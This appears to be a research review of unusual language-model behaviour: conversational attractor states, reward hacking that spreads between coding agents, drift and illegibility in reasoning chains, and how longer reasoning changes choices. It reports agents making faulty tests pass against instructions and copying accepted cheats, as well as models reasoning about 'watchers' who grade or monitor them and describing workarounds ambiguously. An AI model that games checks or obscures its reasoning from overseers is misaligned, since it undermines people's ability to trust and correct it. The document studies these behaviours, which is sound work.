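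Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for such end states more systematically in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Replies from copies of the same model began in similar parts of this 384-dimensional space and moved towards regions typical of that model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar regions.

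The evidence that these regions are separate is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model, then divide it by the spread of the first model's end points. They treat a ratio above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average distance includes the spread of both groups, so the ratio cannot be below 1, and two models with identical end points would score 2. Gemini Flash scored 4.08, which is a clear separation, but four of the eight models scored below 2.

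When Ko and Geiping paired different models, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. But mixing models doesn't always prevent repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), most conversations between two different models ended with both repeating nearly the same sentences within 25 turns.

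### Exaggerated or unhuman?

One explanation of the spiritual conversations is that they exaggerate ordinary human material. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares them to asking ChatGPT to copy an image hundreds of times. Each copy slightly distorts the last, until only a caricature remains. Similarly, if every message were 10% more grateful than the one before it, gratitude would be about 17 times as strong after 30 messages. Each step would be a small departure from human conversation, and the themes would all come from human writing.

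Biases that people share can also build up in this way. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes models that were each trained on the previous one's output. After ten generations, their language had converged on a more regular, less varied form. The paper compares this to laboratory experiments in which people learn a language from one another's attempts and make it more regular.

The other explanation is that the copies reach a state that no human conversation would. This seems right for the last stage, since two people would be very unlikely to send each other thousands of spirals. A perfect imitator wouldn't either, because its replies would match people's at every turn. The spirals are clearly improbable text, which is the first of the four senses of "outside human behaviour", but they don't clearly meet the other three.

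The setting was also unusual, since people get tired or hungry, change the subject and go home. When Anthropic allowed the copies to end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the spiritual stage. Similar behaviour can occur without a second copy. In a test described in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (2026), the user only ever wrote "hi". The model began telling stories, made them increasingly elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, and finally replied with just one or two emojis or a "hi".

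It is less clear why each model ends up where it does. One guess, from the post about GPT-5.2, is that long conversations wear away a model's training as an assistant and expose the base model underneath. Olmo supports this guess, since its early training versions repeated themselves much as the base model did and later ones were more coherent. This could explain repetition, but not why copies of GPT-5.2 draft career plans while copies of Claude discuss consciousness. Developers train their base models on broadly similar human text, so these differences probably come mostly from later training.

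### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents use tools and act with little supervision. When they work in a team, one agent's output becomes another's input. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The designs and predictions were fixed in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

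Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Some problems may lead to more cheating than others, which would widen this gap. But when Vaid planted an accepted cheat in the record, 81 of 84 agents copied it. Two other OpenAI models also cheated more often after seeing one accepted cheat, with gpt-4.1's rate rising from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

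Cheating spread between agents even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheats at 12%.

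The tendency to cheat lasted mainly as long as the text that had prompted it, since the models' weights never changed. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a different experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

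### Is this social copying?

Vaid compares the results to research on social norms, which has found that people break rules more readily after seeing others break them with approval. Some details fit this comparison. Agents copied a teammate's cheat in 84 of 84 cases, but copied the same cheat in only 72 of 84 when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance.

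Other results suggest that the agents were responding less to their teammates than to information about what would pass. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading a sentence that explained how the system accepted work. Without that sentence, agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. The rate didn't change when the cheater recommended the cheat in the team chat. It also made no difference whether cheating code was attributed to a teammate whose work had been accepted or shown anonymously. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat also showed the agents a method that worked, which may be why many copied it even after a rejection.

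People also learn from examples and adjust to lenient examiners, so none of this is clearly outside human behaviour. But the experiments had no human participants, so nobody knows whether 94% of programmers would have cheated in the same position. It is also hard to attribute the copying to imitation of people in general, because Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-5.6-luna both learned from large amounts of human text, yet one never copied an accepted cheat and the other nearly always did.

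## Why do some reasoning models think in strange language?

RLVR rewards a model for its final answer, so the chain of thought can use any words that help produce one. Several reasoning models have moved away from ordinary human language in their chains of thought, which researchers call language drift. People read chains of thought to find out what a model is doing and why, so drift can be a problem even when the answers are right.

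### What the models write

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, the version that learned without human demonstrations, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. It attributes this to the base model, which had learned both languages. Bilingual people also switch languages, as Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, so the switching is not in itself inhuman.

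The reasoning of o3, a 2025 model from OpenAI, was odder. One of its chains of thought contained the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", which 1a3orn (2025) quotes in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*. When Bronson Schoen and colleagues tested o3 for deceptive behaviour, they found that in some tests "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in its reasoning as on ordinary web pages. The odd words were more frequent on science questions, so the subject of the deception tests doesn't explain them.

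Other words looked normal but had changed meaning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model began to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to mean whatever might be grading or monitoring it from outside the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed this only after reading many transcripts by hand. The model also used "Redwood", apparently from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything related to safety or testing. In one test the word appeared about once every 3,000 tokens.

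Some of OpenAI's later models also reasoned in strange language. Sullivan and Koller reprint a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning in which "Ear illusions." appears as a complete sentence between unfinished remarks about code. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the testing company Apollo Research reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Many of the non-Latin words made sense in context as replacements for English ones.

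### Training or longer thinking?

The best evidence that the training reward matters comes from an experiment in which DeepSeek's researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a language bonus, changing nothing else. The bonus equalled the share of words in the model's chain of thought that were in the intended language. That share stayed stable with the bonus, but without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on.

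Reasoning length is harder to rule out as a cause of o3's strange language. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ruled it out for a related trend, the growing share of responses in which the model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it. In one test, this share rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. But that test did not examine the words the model used.

A trained model's style can change somewhat as it runs for longer. When 1a3orn gave DeepSeek V3.2 puzzles about the order of events, it began in fairly complete sentences, but later in the same chain of thought it dropped verbs, left out the spaces after commas and occasionally used a Chinese word. The weights didn't change, so only the growing text can have caused the shift. A person's notes change in a similar way during a long calculation, though, and DeepSeek had also penalised long answers in training, which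 favours a clipped style. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex used foreign words more often when its reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops.

So extra inference compute can bring out odd language, but how odd it gets seems to depend mostly on training.

### What RLVR permits

Sullivan and Koller set out to prove that RLVR allows language drift and that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example responses, limits it. They define drift as KL(human, model) over the whole response, including both the chain of thought z and the answer y, averaged over questions.

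The paper treats an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose average reward never falls. Its first theorem is that such a sequence can drift without limit from human behaviour, whatever the starting model. The proof uses a model that always writes the chain of thought people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. The nth model in the sequence is a mixture that gives the starting model a weight of 1/(n + 1) and this strange model the rest. As n grows, the average reward rises, but the probability of every other chain of thought approaches zero. People do write those other chains, so KL(human, model) grows without limit.

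In their second theorem, Sullivan and Koller define a supervised run as any sequence of models whose loss on a fixed distribution of examples never rises. The drift in such a run has a finite limit. They assume that every possible text has at least a tiny probability in the examples, so a model that ruled out any text would have an infinite loss.

Both theorems are correct, but they have less to do with strange language than they seem to. The proof of the first would also hold for a model that always wrote the most ordinary human solution, because that model would still have stopped writing all the others. The measure therefore counts a loss of variety as drift, even when every word is normal. The limit in the second theorem can be enormous, because it depends on how much the examples differ from human writing, and a model trained to copy gibberish will write gibberish.

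The first theorem also leaves out the KL penalty that many versions of RLVR include. Suppose the penalty has strength β, the reference model stays fixed, and training reaches the theoretical optimum. Then KL(reference, model) can't exceed 1/β, or 10 nats for β = 0.1. Correct responses also keep their original proportions relative to one another, so wording changes only as far as some wordings lead to right answers more often. In practice this protection is often weak or missing. DeepSeek's penalty was very weak, and the Olmo 3 team used none.

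Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their theorems describe what can happen, not what usually does. They cite research in which reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the starting model. They hypothesize that drift arises when a task requires behaviour the base model doesn't already have.

### Does a higher reward require stranger language?

In a third theorem, Sullivan and Koller prove that, whatever the limit on drift, a model allowed to drift further can earn a higher reward. They conclude that developers can't restrain drift without giving up some performance.

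The theorem follows from the choice of KL(human, model) as the measure. A model must always give the right answer to earn the highest possible reward. People sometimes give wrong answers, so KL(human, model) is infinite for a model that never gives one, however well it writes.

Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model copies their solutions word for word and in the right proportions, except that it gives wrong answers only a fraction w of the time. Its drift is

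0.9 × ln(0.9 / (1 − w)) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / w).

The divergence is 0.14 nats if the model is wrong 1% of the time, 1.06 nats if it is wrong once in a million times, and infinite if it is never wrong. Yet everything the never-wrong model writes is something a person would write. With the order reversed, the divergence for that model is only 0.11 nats.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this still changes the language. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a model that kept people's reasoning and changed only the answers would write faulty arguments followed by correct results, so the steps could no longer mean what they appear to mean.

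But the model could instead write the rare human solutions that are correct. If people solve a problem once in a million attempts, a model that reproduces only their successes has a KL(model, human) of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. That is a large departure from typical human answers, but a reader could still follow every line, so the theorem doesn't show that a very capable model must become unreadable.

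Sullivan and Koller report no experiments on this theorem, but they cite DeepSeek's language bonus as a case where restraining language reduced performance. In DeepSeek's experiment, the bonus lowered coding scores only slightly and left mathematics scores about the same.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for a similar trade-off across models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models and gave increasingly long portions of each to two much weaker models, to measure how much the reasoning helped them reach the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th for helpfulness.

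Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for the helpfulness of its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate and ranked third for helpfulness. The test also can't distinguish strange wording from skipped steps that a weak reader needs but a strong model may not. It gives some evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and helpfulness in current models, but doesn't show that developers can't avoid it.

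### Drift in small models

Sullivan and Koller tested their hypothesis on three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They trained each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, five times with RLVR and five times with supervised training on worked solutions. The problems are easy, but they are hard enough for such small models that they could stand in for a difficult new task.

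To measure readability, the researchers cut off each chain of thought at ten points and had three other small models predict the answer from the truncated text, without seeing the question. A prediction counted as a success if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. In a second test, they used models from the other four runs of the same kind as readers, to find out whether separate runs drifted in the same direction.

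The table gives accuracy in per cent. Sullivan and Koller compared model versions of roughly equal accuracy, and a negative gap means the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised training.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised training | Gap, outside readers | Gap, readers from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 | 23 | 32 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
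| Gemma | 3 | 12 | 24 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 61 | 79 | 63 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The base models didn't stop after answering a question, but went on to invent and answer others. The accuracy figures count a response as correct if either its first or its last answer was right. RLVR scored only the last answer, and by that standard Qwen began at 20%. About two thirds of its improvement therefore came from learning to stop, which is sharpening because it required no new way of reasoning. Qwen's language hardly drifted during this training.

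Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their reasoning became harder to follow, even for models from other RLVR runs with the same starting point and training problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run developed its own habits.

The changes were mild compared with o3's. In one problem, a man takes his new dog to a groomer who charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. A Llama model trained by RLVR wrote that "The total cost of the dog is $100" and then reached the right answer, $70. In another, it subtracted 2 from 25 by writing "2 - 25 = 23". Both lines are wrong, but RLVR rewarded the responses because their final answers were right.

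The hypothesis fits these results, but three models are a weak test of it. Qwen was far better at mathematics from the start, and it may differ from the other two in many ways besides how new the task was to it. The readers were also very small models, which might fail to follow a sentence that most people would understand. The supervised models learned to copy a standard style of worked solution, which probably made their answers easier to guess.

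### A measurement that went wrong

A widely cited study overstated how strange R1's reasoning was. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models and reported that R1, R1-Zero and another open model, QwQ, often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before returning to clear prose for the answer. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the models were using text people couldn't read. Sullivan and Koller cite this result as evidence of drift.

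Jose accessed R1 through a commercial service that passes requests to various hosting companies, and his R1 requests went to one called Targon. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran the experiment with Jose's code and another host, Novita. Both runs had R1 answer 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility.

| Result for R1 | Original run | Rerun |
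|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Scores of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

No response in the rerun scored above 5, and nostalgebraist found no real gibberish. The two runs differed most on the questions where the original reasoning was least legible, with an average score of 7 or more. R1 got 78% of these wrong in the original run and 48% wrong in the rerun. If the strange text had been a better way of thinking, the clearer version should have done worse. It seems much more likely that something was wrong with the way Targon ran the model.

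Jose found the rerun convincing and said he should have checked which hosts were running the model properly. He still thought illegible reasoning might help a model somewhat, even if clear reasoning would help it more. He also expected his results for QwQ to depend less on the host, though he wasn't confident.

The correction removes much of the evidence that R1 thinks in gibberish. It doesn't affect DeepSeek's account of language mixing in R1-Zero or the findings about o3, which came from people working with OpenAI. It also shows that a fault in the system running a model can produce strange text without any drift in training.

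### Useful shorthand or accident?

1a3orn's essay lists six possible causes of strange reasoning, which can act together. One is that the strange language works better than ordinary language. A model might start using a word in a slightly special sense because this saves effort, then do the same with more words until outsiders can't follow. If this is the cause, removing the strange words should greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

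Another possibility is that the strange words don't help the model reason. RLVR usually raises the probability of every token in a successful response, including tokens that didn't contribute to the success. If a model happens to repeat a word after a good piece of reasoning, training reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important match. If so, removing these words should make little difference to the model's performance.

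Such accidents would also explain why Sullivan and Koller's runs drifted in different directions. A useless word will appear in both good and bad responses, so its rewards and penalties should roughly cancel over time. But they won't cancel exactly in any one run. A few lucky successes early in a run can make the word common, much as a harmless mutation can spread through a small population by chance.

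Meta's researchers saw something similar when they trained a coding model called CWM. They report, in a passage Schoen quotes in a comment on 1a3orn's essay, that gibberish usually earned less reward and became rarer at first. It could become more common later if some responses containing gibberish happened to succeed and training reinforced them.

A third suggestion is that meaningless text helps a model break out of a repetitive line of thought, as a walk might help a person. One of the essay's readers reported silently chanting "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind. Researchers can read such text in a model's chain of thought, though people can usually keep theirs private.

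In a later analysis, 1a3orn argued that much of the apparent shorthand in open models comes from human notes. DeepSeek V3.2 abbreviated animal names in its puzzles, writing "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish". Each of these abbreviations takes two tokens, while each full word takes one. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the words written out. This fits imitation of human notes better than a shorthand invented to save tokens.

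Even some of the mistakes look human. One chain of thought contained 也不知到, a misspelling of the Chinese phrase 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters, 到 and 道, are pronounced the same, and people who type Chinese by sound often make this kind of mistake. The model doesn't type, so it probably learned the error from text that people typed.

### Is drift the default?

In 2026 Schoen, 1a3orn and nostalgebraist disagreed about how far these findings generalise. Schoen argues that training on outcomes alone normally makes words shift in meaning unless developers prevent it. He compares the result to hurried private notes, which may be in English and still be very hard for anyone else to follow. He does not claim that models invent a language from nothing.

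1a3orn and nostalgebraist think that drift depends on how a model is trained, especially the style of reasoning it learned before reinforcement learning. They regard o3 as an outlier. By their account, models from DeepSeek, Google, xAI, Alibaba and others write much closer to normal English, although some are more capable than o3. 1a3orn suspects that the GPT-5 models inherited their odd words by training on o3's reasoning. If so, those models aren't independent evidence that reinforcement learning produces such words.

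Schoen replies that the readable models prove little, because their developers may have trained the reasoning text itself to look normal. DeepSeek did this with R1, giving it conversational examples to copy and rewarding it for keeping to one language. According to nostalgebraist, this reply makes the theory too hard to refute, because strange reasoning counts as evidence for it and readable reasoning can always be explained by unseen training.

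Developers' disclosures so far don't settle the matter. Redwood Research reports in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the models that scored responses in some of OpenAI's recent training runs could also read the chains of thought. Anthropic accidentally did the same with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These rewards could therefore have affected the wording of the reasoning, perhaps without anyone intending it, so Claude's readable reasoning is poor evidence about what training on outcomes alone would produce.

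Training on the reasoning text doesn't always make it clearer. Schoen reports that o3's heavy repetition of words like "disclaim" and "illusions" seems to have come mostly from its later safety training, which included supervised training on chains of thought. The shifts in meaning came earlier, during reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* speculates that pressure on the reasoning text originally made o3 so odd, but offers no direct evidence from o3's training.

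R1-Zero is probably the fairest test, because DeepSeek published the reward and didn't constrain how the model worded its reasoning. The reasoning became harder to read and mixed languages, which supports Schoen, but nostalgebraist considers it much easier to follow than o3's. Some drift therefore seems likely when developers reward only outcomes, but vocabulary as strange as o3's probably has a further cause.

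### Models of late 2026

By late 2026, users were complaining about odd wording in the text models wrote for them, as well as in the models' reasoning. Sullivan and Koller mention "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's models, and online tools that translate it into plain English. One such tool turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". The original is clumsy, but a programmer could work it out. It is closer to workplace jargon than to o3's strings of unrelated words.

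OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reasoning that is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because there is less of it. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often left them empty or nearly empty. Its wording was also somewhat more ambiguous in a test with impossible coding tasks. It tended to describe a workaround as a normal way of organising code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way round the rules. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did no significant direct grading of the chain of thought.

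Astra can also reason in a strange style on request, such as alternating capital and small letters throughout. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, it followed such instructions 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5. The better a model becomes at this, the harder it is to tell from the style of its reasoning how training has changed its language.

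## Do models choose more or less like people when they reason for longer?

A model's choices may be humanlike even when the wording of its reasoning is strange, or the reverse. To find out whether extra reasoning leads to unhuman choices, researchers give models and people the same tasks and compare their answers. The results seem contradictory. In some studies longer reasoning makes models more like people, and in others it makes them more selfish, easier to distract or less consistent. Differences in what the studies varied explain much of this contradiction.

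### What each comparison can show

Many studies compare a reasoning model with a different model that answers immediately, so their results mix the effects of training and inference compute. An early example is *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), which reports that human-like intuitive mistakes appeared in OpenAI's earlier models and disappeared in ChatGPT.

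Running one model at several effort levels isolates the effect of inference compute, because the weights stay the same. This works only if the effort setting changes how much the model writes, and sometimes it barely does. Researchers also have to set the effort themselves. If they only compare a model's longer responses with its shorter ones, the extra length may be a result of the model's behaviour rather than its cause, because a model tends to write more once its reasoning has gone wrong.

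Other studies compare models with people who answered in a hurry or after deliberating. These studies can show whether longer reasoning shifts the answers of models and people in the same direction. But they isolate the effect of inference compute only if a single model gives both the quick and the slow model answers.

### Weighing evidence

In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026), Guiomar, Torre and colleagues used a game with four buttons that showed red or green when pressed. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then had to name the biased one. Up to three buttons were unavailable in any round. Forty-six people played 4,600 games, and a range of language models played more than 55,000. Some models played at both low and high effort.

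A red result multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one, relative to any other button, by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. A green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so one green outweighs two reds. A perfect player adds up the evidence on this basis and names the button with the most in its favour. To describe how real players fell short of this, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a formula for the remembered evidence h after round t:

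h(t) = (1 − β) × h(t − 1) + new evidence.

A player with β = 0 gives all past evidence its full weight. With β = 0.5, evidence from three rounds ago counts for an eighth of its original weight, and a negative β gives early evidence too much weight. A second number, κ, measures how firmly the player acts on the evidence. At κ = 0 the choice is random, and at high κ the player almost always picks the button with the most support.

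People were right in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. In most of the reasoning models, higher effort brought β closer to 0 and raised κ for the final answer, which made them more like people. In one example, gpt-oss-20b at low effort kept favouring a button that had looked best early on, even after later evidence started to favour another, but at high effort it switched.

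The weights were the same at both effort levels, so this is good evidence that inference compute alone can make a model's judgements more like people's. But people were fairly good at the task, and any model that improves from guessing towards perfect play will resemble them at some point. Some models already drew better conclusions than people from the evidence they had collected, so more reasoning might make them less like people again. Higher effort helped much less with deciding which button to press next. The best quarter of the human players were clearly better at that than any model.

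### Nudges

Cherep, Maes and Singh's *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026) reports signs of such overshooting. A nudge is a change in how options are presented, such as making one of them the default. The models played a game in which the player spent a few points for each hidden prize value they revealed in a table, then chose a basket of prizes. The researchers ran about 300 to 340 trials for each type of nudge and compared the models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study.

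People accepted a default basket 88% of the time. More reasoning took GPT-5 from accepting it more often than people did (99% of the time at minimal effort) to accepting it less often at medium effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also accepted it less often than people did at medium effort.

In the test with suggestions, the game suggested a random basket either at the start or after the player had made a provisional choice, so the timing carried no information. People took 35% of the early suggestions and 25% of the late ones. GPT-5 took 64% and 13% at minimal reasoning effort, and 60% and 13% at low effort. At medium effort, the gap between its early and late acceptance rates shrank to about the same size as people's, but medium effort cost over 100 times as much as minimal effort in the test with defaults.

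The direction of the effect could also depend on the model. In another test, revealing values was cheaper in one row of the table, and people started with that row 57% of the time even when it wasn't the most useful one. All the models did so more often than people. With higher reasoning effort, GPT-5 did it less often and Gemini 2.5 Pro did it more often.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models to stand in for people in surveys. They give the model a description of a real person and compare its answers with that person's. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tested three models with thinking off and on. Thinking raised the correlation with real people's answers by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, but did not change it significantly for Ministral 3. In the best case, Qwen 3's correlation rose from 0.504 to 0.590.

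Thinking also made the answers more varied, which matters because simulated respondents can be too alike. The spread of Gemma 4's answers rose from 83% to 93% of the human spread. On the researchers' hardware, each answer took 3 to 21 times as long with thinking on.

Raising reasoning effort from low to high may have less effect than turning reasoning on. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that simulated respondents matched real ones about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning settings. The two results come from different models and surveys, so they don't conflict. Together they suggest that reasoning improves survey answers modestly or not at all.

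### Cooperation in economic games

The best-known evidence that reasoning makes models less like people comes from games about money. In a public goods game, four players each have 100 points and choose whether to contribute them to a shared pot. The software doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, so each player always does better by keeping them, but if all four contribute, they end up with 200 each.

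In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran this game and five others 100 times per model. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated in the public goods game and in the prisoner's dilemma, a similar game for two players. The last column shows the average percentage of its points that each model gave away in the dictator game, in which the other player has no say.

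| Comparison | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 49.6 → 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47.3 → 29.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 48.8 → 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41.0 → 32.1 |

Only the last row compares a model with itself, and its cooperation fell by just a few points. The drops of 76 and 98 points in the public goods game come from pairs of models that also had different training. From this table alone, we would probably attribute those larger drops to the difference in training.

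However, Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out a chain of thought before it chose in the public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps of reasoning, and most of the fall happened by five or six steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. GPT-4o's weights didn't change, so extra inference compute can have a large effect on cooperation.

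The content of the model's reasoning probably matters more than its length. GPT-4o had to write a numbered analysis, and in one trial its last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A model that sets out a problem like a game-theory textbook will tend to reach the textbook's answer, which is to keep the money. People who write about this game often reason this way, so the chain of thought may closely imitate an economist's reasoning even if the model doesn't choose as an ordinary player would.

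Li and Shirado point out that reasoning may affect people similarly. In 2012, David Rand and colleagues found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute, and concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect. Other researchers dispute this, and one later experiment found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish. If Rand and colleagues are right, reasoning makes both people and models less cooperative, though the effect on models is much larger in some cases.

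The direction of change also doesn't tell us which model is closer to people, and Li and Shirado tested no people themselves. If half of the people in some group contributed, o1 at 20% would be closer to them than GPT-4o at 96%. These models' quick answers are partly a product of training, since developers train assistants to be considerate. A model that starts out cooperating almost every time could therefore become more like people by becoming more selfish. Gemini's fall from 100% to 2% is too large to explain this way, unless hardly anyone in the group contributed.

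The difference adds up when models play repeatedly. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, GPT-4o became less cooperative and o1 became more cooperative, so o1 wasn't following a fixed rule of always keeping its points.

### When thinking makes people worse

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested the models of the time on six of these tasks. In one, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. People often learn to recognise such patterns without being able to explain them, and trying to explain them can make their judgements less accurate.

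On 440 of the problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering immediately, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. This gap of 36.3 percentage points is the largest loss, but it combines the effects of training and inference compute. GPT-4o with a chain of thought scored 62.5%, apparently on the same problems, so most of the loss occurs without changing the model. On the full set of 4,400 problems, a chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's score from 87.5% to 64.4%. Six other models lost between 1.8 and 8.8 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with reasoning.

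Two other tasks gave similar results. In a face recognition test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2% when it used a chain of thought. In the other task, it had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, where an obvious rule worked for only 80% of them. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list without a chain of thought and 12.5 with one. When it reasoned, it kept looking for a general rule, as people do when they have to explain their choices, although the right answers were already in the conversation.

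On the remaining three tasks, longer reasoning didn't affect models the way it affects people. People choose worse apartments when they deliberate over dozens of facts they saw for a second each, probably because they can't remember them all. A model can reread the facts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the best apartment more often with a chain of thought (72% of the time, up from 62%, at the middle level of difficulty). A chain of thought also made GPT-4o much better at spotting contradictions, whereas people get worse at this after trying to explain the contradiction away. On a problem about tilting glasses of water, models' performance didn't change reliably.

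Liu and colleagues had predicted this division. They expected models to share the difficulties people have because of the limits of language, but not those that come from limited memory or from physical experience. If that is right, more inference compute will reproduce only some of the effects of human deliberation, even in a model that has learned entirely from human text.

### Do models spend time where people do?

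Another approach is to test whether models think longest about the problems that take people longest, regardless of the answers they give. Andrea de Varda and colleagues at MIT compared people's response times with the number of tokens in a model's chain of thought on seven kinds of problem in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both.

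*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 used with people's response times on seven kinds of problem. The correlation averaged 0.57 within each kind and was 0.97 across the averages for the seven kinds. Hu and Wang then tested whether the match depends on inference compute by running two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven kinds. The average correlation within each kind was practically unchanged, at 0.570, 0.567 and 0.562 on a transformed scale.

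Hu and Wang conclude that the match comes from training and that changing the effort setting doesn't disturb it. But their experiment can't show much about longer reasoning, because the setting hardly changed the length of the reasoning chains, and on arithmetic it made almost no difference. They write that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length, and their statistical tests were inconclusive.

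The correlation also doesn't measure how long a model reasons overall. Hu and Wang correlate the logarithm of a model's token count with the logarithm of the time people take. If a model reasoned ten times as long about every problem, even "2 + 2", each token logarithm would rise by the same constant and the correlation would not change.

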